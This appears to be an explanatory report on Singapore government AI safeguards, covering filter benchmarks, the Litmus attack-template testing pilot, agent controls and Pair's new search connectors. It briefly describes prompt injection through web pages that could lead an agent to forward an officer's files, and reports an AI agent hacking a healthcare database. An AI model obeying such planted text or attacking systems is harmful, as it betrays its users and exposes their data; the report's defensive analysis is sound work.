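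LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, a test of harmful text in Singapore's languages, while the best commercial or open-source competitor scored 69.6. It also led in Chinese and Malay. It lost only 1.5 points when the researchers added misspellings and stray punctuation. But the same team made both RabakBench and LionGuard 2 and used the same categories of harm for both, which gave LionGuard 2 an advantage over filters designed around other definitions.

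LionGuard 2's clearest weakness is Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages. It scored 66.6 on the Tamil part of RabakBench, behind Google's filter at 73.4 and its own predecessor at 69.1. The researchers tried adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil text to the training data, but the Tamil score fell to 23.1. An agency that relied on LionGuard 2 alone would give Tamil speakers weaker protection than other users.

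The overall verdict also contradicts the individual harm scores in about 4% of cases. The filter may rate a text "unsafe" without placing it in any harm category, or place it in a category but rate it safe overall. Relying on OpenAI's embedding model is also a practical problem, because that model has to process every text the filter screens, and a change to it could force GovTech to retrain the classifier. GovTech has since released a "lite" version that instead uses a downloadable Google model, which an agency could run on its own machines.

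An outside test gave much less favourable results. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on culturally sensitive material from across Southeast Asia, measuring how well each ranked harmful text above harmless text. On models' answers, LionGuard 2 scored 44 out of 100, the lowest of all the filters tested, while the best scored about 74. It did better on users' prompts, where its score of 65.7 ranked near the middle.

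Tasawong and colleagues were presenting a rival filter, and their test included languages such as Thai and Burmese, which LionGuard 2's developers do not claim it supports. But LionGuard 2 also came last on answers written in English, so unsupported languages can't fully explain its ranking. Chatbots are more likely to write politely than bluntly, and a filter trained mainly on blunt forum comments may struggle with a fluent, polite answer that rests on an offensive assumption.

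### Litmus and the two-chatbot pilot

Filters work while people are using an application, whereas Litmus, a testing service for safety and security, checks the application beforehand and can repeat the tests whenever developers change it. *Litmus*, GovTech's developer page on the service, labels it a "proof of concept".

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot that the safety tests grew out of. Most published safety tests examine a model on its own, but the pilot tested whole applications, because the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the filters can each make the same model more or less safe. Each test sent a message to the application and examined the reply, without looking at what happened inside.

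The team first chose the three kinds of failure it judged most important to a government: undesirable content such as hate speech; specialised legal, financial or medical advice; and political content that could make the public service appear partisan. Testers can leave out categories that don't fit, so a biology teaching bot would not fail for discussing medicine.

The pilot covered two chatbots that agencies were preparing to release to the public. The researchers wrote or collected 1,600 basic prompts, some in Singlish, each aimed at one risk. They then applied templates for known attack methods to produce 33,600 harder prompts. Comparing responses to the two sets shows whether an application that refuses a plain request will also refuse a disguised one.

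A second LLM judged whether each reply was a refusal. The researchers preferred this to an ordinary harmful-language filter because a reply can be inoffensive but still unwanted by the agency. For example, a refund chatbot's kind reply to a message about self-harm may contain no harmful language, but its owner may not want it to handle the subject at all. The safety score is the percentage of prompts that receive a safe response.

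Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early, that the developers fixed problems before release, and that the people responsible for the chatbots became more confident in them. Their paper does not give either chatbot's score, describe the fixes, or provide results from before and after the fixes, so readers can't tell how much safer the two chatbots became. The pilot does show that GovTech can test real applications on this scale.

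Goh and colleagues say the test does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every question would get full marks. They also don't set a pass mark, because acceptable risk depends on the application. The prompts were single messages, so the pilot did not test whether a user could gradually get a chatbot to give unsafe answers over a long conversation.

### Which of the three tools use these services?

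GovTech's public descriptions do not confirm that Pair, AIBots or SmartCompose uses Sentinel, the off-topic filter, LionGuard 2 or Litmus. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) advises agencies to test applications with Litmus and apply Sentinel before launch. The same article describes how Pair protects data, but does not mention Pair using either service. For AIBots, GovTech lists the cloud services, database and programming languages behind the platform, but none of these four tools. SmartCompose detects personal data, as Cloak does, but GovTech does not name the software that SmartCompose uses.

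Tan and colleagues say that LionGuard 2 is running in internal government systems, and Chua and colleagues say that the off-topic filter has been running in them since September 2024, but neither paper names a product. The chatbots in the Litmus pilot almost certainly did not include any of the three tools, because Pair and AIBots serve officers rather than the public and SmartCompose drafts emails. When the ministry mentioned testing to Parliament, it could have meant Litmus or something else.

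If the tools use Sentinel's filters, they most plausibly get them through PlatformAI. Any product that gets its models from PlatformAI would also receive the filters, but Thian does not report which products do this.

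## What does the government say it has learned, and how are AI agents changing the safeguards?

The government set out most of its stated lessons in several articles in the journal ETHOS in January 2025. These lessons mainly concern tools that write text. GovTech has since begun testing AI agents, which can also take actions. Ministers admit that they understand the risks of agents less well.

### Lessons from the writing tools

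Agencies should start with a problem and then decide whether AI suits it, according to ETHOS's *AI in the Public Service* (2025), which gives the central government's view. GovTech did this with HDB's emails. The central AI team said in ETHOS that LaunchPad, the site where officers post problems, has a "magic wand" that uses an LLM to turn a vague complaint into a clearer question.

Even so, few experiments spread across the government. GovTech's technology chief reported in ETHOS that its staff had worked with 13 agencies since 2023 and run 21 AI experiments, one of which had reached government-wide use. The other 20 may still have succeeded, since some tools, such as one for social workers, may be useful in only one ministry.

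The central government's article also recommends matching controls to risk, on the grounds that most government tasks are not high-risk. The revision of IM8 follows this principle. For cases that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, the article leaves the decision to agency leaders, because "no one else can own the risk calculations".

This only works if the people deciding can judge risks. According to the article, officers who doubt their competence tend to avoid new tools, and having officers who can't make sound risk assessments is "a risk in itself". Overconfident officers are a greater safety concern, especially on AIBots, where creators initially decide whether their own bots are high-risk. To address this, GovTech was developing online training courses, and the central team tracked how officers used the tools to see which skills they lacked. Neither article reports whether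 trained officers catch more mistakes.

More recently, Open Government Products (OGP) has said that AI could help officers with their core work, but that "most use it only for basic tasks like search and rewriting". It now wants Pair to show officers how others in similar roles use AI. Basic tasks are safer in that their results are easier to check. An officer who asks Pair to shorten her own paragraph can easily see whether the meaning has changed, but if she asks it to analyse 2,000 survey responses, she can't check the result without redoing much of the work. OGP's plan would therefore make Pair more useful but also make its output harder for officers to check.

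### How much time does Pair save?

OGP's latest figures cover the third quarter of 2026:

| Measure | Figure | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated average time saved per task | 75 minutes | Down 7% |
| Estimated total time saved per month | 1.51 million hours | Down 7% |
| User satisfaction with Pair Chat | 4.1 out of 5 | Up 0.4 |
| Monthly cost per active user | $10.40 | Up $3.01 |
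| Total cost for the quarter | $2.95 million | Up 35% |

OGP does not explain how it estimates time saved. It might ask officers how long a task would have taken without Pair, or assign a fixed saving to each type of task. Either method could be badly wrong. OGP also does not say whether it subtracts the time officers spend checking and correcting the output.

The total is about 16 hours a month for each active user, or 45 minutes per working day. Users in a UK civil service trial of generative AI tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to a UK government press release. The tools and users differed, so the lower UK figure doesn't prove OGP wrong.

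OGP's figure of 75 minutes saved per task also seems high if, as OGP says, most officers use Pair only to search and rewrite. A minority of officers with very large jobs, such as analysing thousands of documents, could be raising the average, in which case the typical officer saves much less.

Pair could be good value for money even if OGP's estimate of the hours it saves is far too high. Its costs work out to about 65 cents for each hour it supposedly saves, and would be only $6.50 per hour if the true saving were a tenth of the estimate. But this calculation leaves out the cost of any mistakes. Pair's infrastructure costs also rose 49% in the quarter to $2.25 million, while monthly users fell slightly.

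The satisfaction score is weak evidence of quality, since an officer may be pleased with a fluent answer that is wrong. Open Government Products (OGP) also does not state how many people gave ratings. A better measure might come from Pair Rome, a set of tests OGP built in late 2024 to check the quality of answers in the Singapore government's context, but neither of OGP's report cards includes its scores.

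GovTech's technology chief reported 12,850 SmartCompose emails across 90 agencies by January 2025. At the reported saving of 14.6 minutes per email, that comes to about 3,100 hours. He did not say how GovTech measured the drafting times or how many drafts needed correcting.

### What the August 2026 answer left out

Saktiandi Supaat, a member of Parliament, asked how many agencies had deployed generative AI and how the government measured productivity gains, service improvements and risks. MDDI (2026) replied on 4 August 2026 that the "depth and maturity" of adoption remained uneven across agencies. It said that simply counting AI systems would not meaningfully measure progress, and that agencies assess benefits, costs and risks themselves.

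The ministry's point about counting systems is reasonable, since many may be chatbots that nobody opens. But Saktiandi had asked for the number of agencies, which is easier to count. Leaving assessment to agencies makes sense because they know their own work. But without a common method or published results, Parliament can't tell whether one agency's safeguards work better than another's.

Neither the August answer nor OGP's report cards give figures for wrong answers, data leaks or blocked prompts, and the ETHOS articles discuss errors only in general terms. The closest thing to an incident report is a parliamentary reply about outside attacks. After an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian healthcare database, members of Parliament asked whether Singapore's systems could withstand such agents. Josephine Teo replied on 6 October 2026 that no agency had received a report of a cyberattack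 on its systems by an unsupervised AI agent, according to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026). Her answer doesn't cover mistakes or leaks by officers using Pair, AIBots or SmartCompose.

### Pair can now search the web and SharePoint

Pair's new connectors for the web and SharePoint work in both Pair Chat and custom assistants. OGP's release notes describe what the connectors do but mention no safeguards for them, and Pair's main public page does not mention web or SharePoint search. OGP may well have safeguards that it hasn't published.

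Web search could send information to another company. Suppose an officer is drafting a paper on an unannounced change to housing grants and asks Pair how other countries have handled similar changes. If Pair includes details of the plan in its search query, the search provider will receive them. OGP's promise that LLM providers will not log data does not cover the search provider, although IM8's rules on outside services that handle an application's text might.

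SharePoint search makes it easier to combine files that are harmless on their own but sensitive together, because a single question could bring up staff postings, budgets and meeting notes. The connector probably searches only files that the officer already has permission to open, as such tools usually do, but these may include files in a folder that a colleague shared too widely.

A web page can also contain text written to manipulate an AI model, such as an instruction to ignore the user's request. If Pair followed that instruction, the officer might get a misleading answer. An agent that could send emails might forward the officer's files to the attacker.

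### Why an agent's mistake can spread

MDDI (2025) told Parliament on 6 November 2025 that agents can start and carry out actions such as sending emails or updating records and software, and that the risks of using them "can have cascading consequences". It said the government was therefore taking a "careful approach".

Suppose the leave bot could change leave records and send emails, and it misreads the policy. It concludes that staff may carry over five days of leave when the limit is ten. A chatbot would give the wrong number to one colleague, who may question it. But an agent told to close the year's leave accounts could remove up to five days from each of 400 employees and email them their new balances. Managers might then refuse holidays based on the wrong records. The agency would have to correct the records and find every decision that relied on them.

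The existing safeguards might not help. Officers are responsible for the output they use, but here there may be no draft for anyone to read before the agent acts. A text filter such as those in Sentinel would probably pass the emails, because they are polite and on-topic.

### What ministers have said about agent trials

The government was testing agents well before it had settled the rules for them. On 28 August 2025, Teo said agencies were experimenting with agents to help people with business licence applications and social aid paperwork, according to The Star. GovTech announced the same day that selected officers would get Google Agentspace, a platform for using and building agents. GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* reported that IT administrators could control access and check that activity followed data security policies.

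On 14 October 2025, MDDI (2025) told Parliament that many risks from agents were extensions of existing ones, so existing guidelines applied. GovTech was experimenting with agents "with care", and the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems". Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, used the same words in Parliament on 7 October 2026 and also said that agencies were still running trials.

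The repeated sentence suggests slow progress on the broader national rules, although GovTech issued guidance for government agents in the meantime. Ministers have also become more open about what they don't know. In July 2026, Teo said the errors, risks and safety issues that arise from agents "are honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). By 6 October, she was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*).

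### AI Assistant Desk and the agent registry

GovTech's main proposal for controlling officers' agents is AI Assistant Desk, a suite of tools meant to give every government employee a secure personal assistant. In June 2026, The Star reported that some officers were testing it and that GovTech planned a wider rollout later in the year. Goh Wei Boon, GovTech's chief executive, said it includes customisable rules, approved AI tools, and a registry that tracks each agent's owner and activities. The security layers would stay the same when GovTech added or replaced an outside company's AI tool.

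The rules could forbid agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and limit how many people an agent may email at once. The Star presented these as possibilities, not settled policy. Automated checkers would also look for offensive language in prompts and outputs.

Rules on actions can work even when the model misunderstands its task. If the software gives the leave agent no way to delete files, it can't delete one after misreading an instruction. A limit on recipients could stop it from emailing all 400 employees at once. But neither rule would prevent it from replacing a correct leave balance with a wrong one. A ban on outside email would be impractical for an agent that answers residents, which is presumably one reason GovTech wants customisable rules.

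GovTech does not appear to have announced the wider rollout by early December 2026. The registry was still in development on 4 November, when Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, described it to Parliament. The registry will help agencies track the agents they deploy and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

Lau said that trust in an agent depends on knowing its identity, what it may do and who is accountable for it. "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," she told Parliament. The registry would make it easier to find the responsible officer after the leave agent's mistake, and a record of the agent's activities could show which balances it had changed. The registry would not prevent the mistake by itself, and GovTech has not explained whether it will detect agents that officers fail to register.

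Two days after Lau's speech, GovTech and two other agencies issued an advisory on personal AI agents. It warned users that "you cannot treat them like human assistants" and give them the same broad access and trust, according to CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* (2026). The same caution applies to the assistant that GovTech wants to give every officer, because access to more files and systems makes an assistant both more useful and more dangerous.

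### The agentic AI standard

GovTech has also released a government-wide agentic AI standard, which Goh mentioned in a speech on 17 April 2026. Thian describes it as guidance on common threats to AI agents and the best ways to secure them, but does not list its requirements. The standard adds to the IM8 rule that the AI Development Group must review an agentic application before deployment.

A separate national framework for organisations in general gives some idea of the government's thinking. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to require human approval of actions at set checkpoints. It also recommends testing agents, restricting them to approved services and training their users. Government agencies commented on the framework while the Infocomm Media Development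 Authority was developing it, but the internal standard may differ.

A sensible checkpoint for the leave agent would come just before it changed any balances. The officer could compare a few proposed changes with the policy and notice that the carry-over limit was wrong. If the agent asked for approval every time it opened a file, she might start clicking "yes" without reading.

### Classifying code and the officers who write it

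AI agents also write software. Human reviewers used to check code for security and compliance by hand, but an agent can write thousands of lines in minutes. GovInsider's *Governments spent years classifying data. Now they need to classify codes too* (2026) reports that Chang Sau Sheong, GovTech's technology chief, argued on 19 May that the government now needs to classify code as it already classifies data.

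GovInsider does not report what the classes would be. Their likely purpose is to decide which AI tools may read a piece of code and how carefully someone must review the code those tools write. Data labels alone may not be enough for this. A program that checks passwords may contain no personal data, but a flaw in it could expose thousands of records. GovTech already makes some distinctions of this kind. It says its engineers' access to coding tools such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code depends on their role and on "code sensitivity requirements".

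GovTech has also built an AI reviewer that flags bugs, security weaknesses and breaches of the rules. GovTech is working with research laboratories on formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that code behaves as intended. Most agencies were still experimenting with coding assistants, the second of five levels on a scale Chang used. They had not reached the stage where several AI agents build software together.

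Chang also worried about officers without technical training building their own tools. He said this had "opened up a Pandora's box" because they "might not know what they're dabbling with". A month earlier, Goh had said that GovTech wanted to enable officers to do more "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and AI writes it. GovTech can do this and still address Chang's concern only if the platforms catch mistakes that the officers would not recognise.

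Nurses at KKH, a Singapore hospital, have already built such a tool on Pair. It has a chatbot that answers questions about treatment protocols and a calculator that works out doses from a child's weight. GovInsider's *What happens when you give frontline workers a government AI platform* reports that the tool cut the time needed to calculate doses from minutes to seconds and logged more than 200 conversations in two months. The hospital's pharmacy division has asked to add its own data, and SingHealth is discussing wider use.

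The nurses know far more about children's doses than a GovTech engineer does, so they are well placed to spot a bad answer. But they may be less likely to foresee how the software could fail, such as when someone enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. The tool shows a red warning when a dose is too high, which should catch that mistake in many cases, but it can't catch a dose that is too low.
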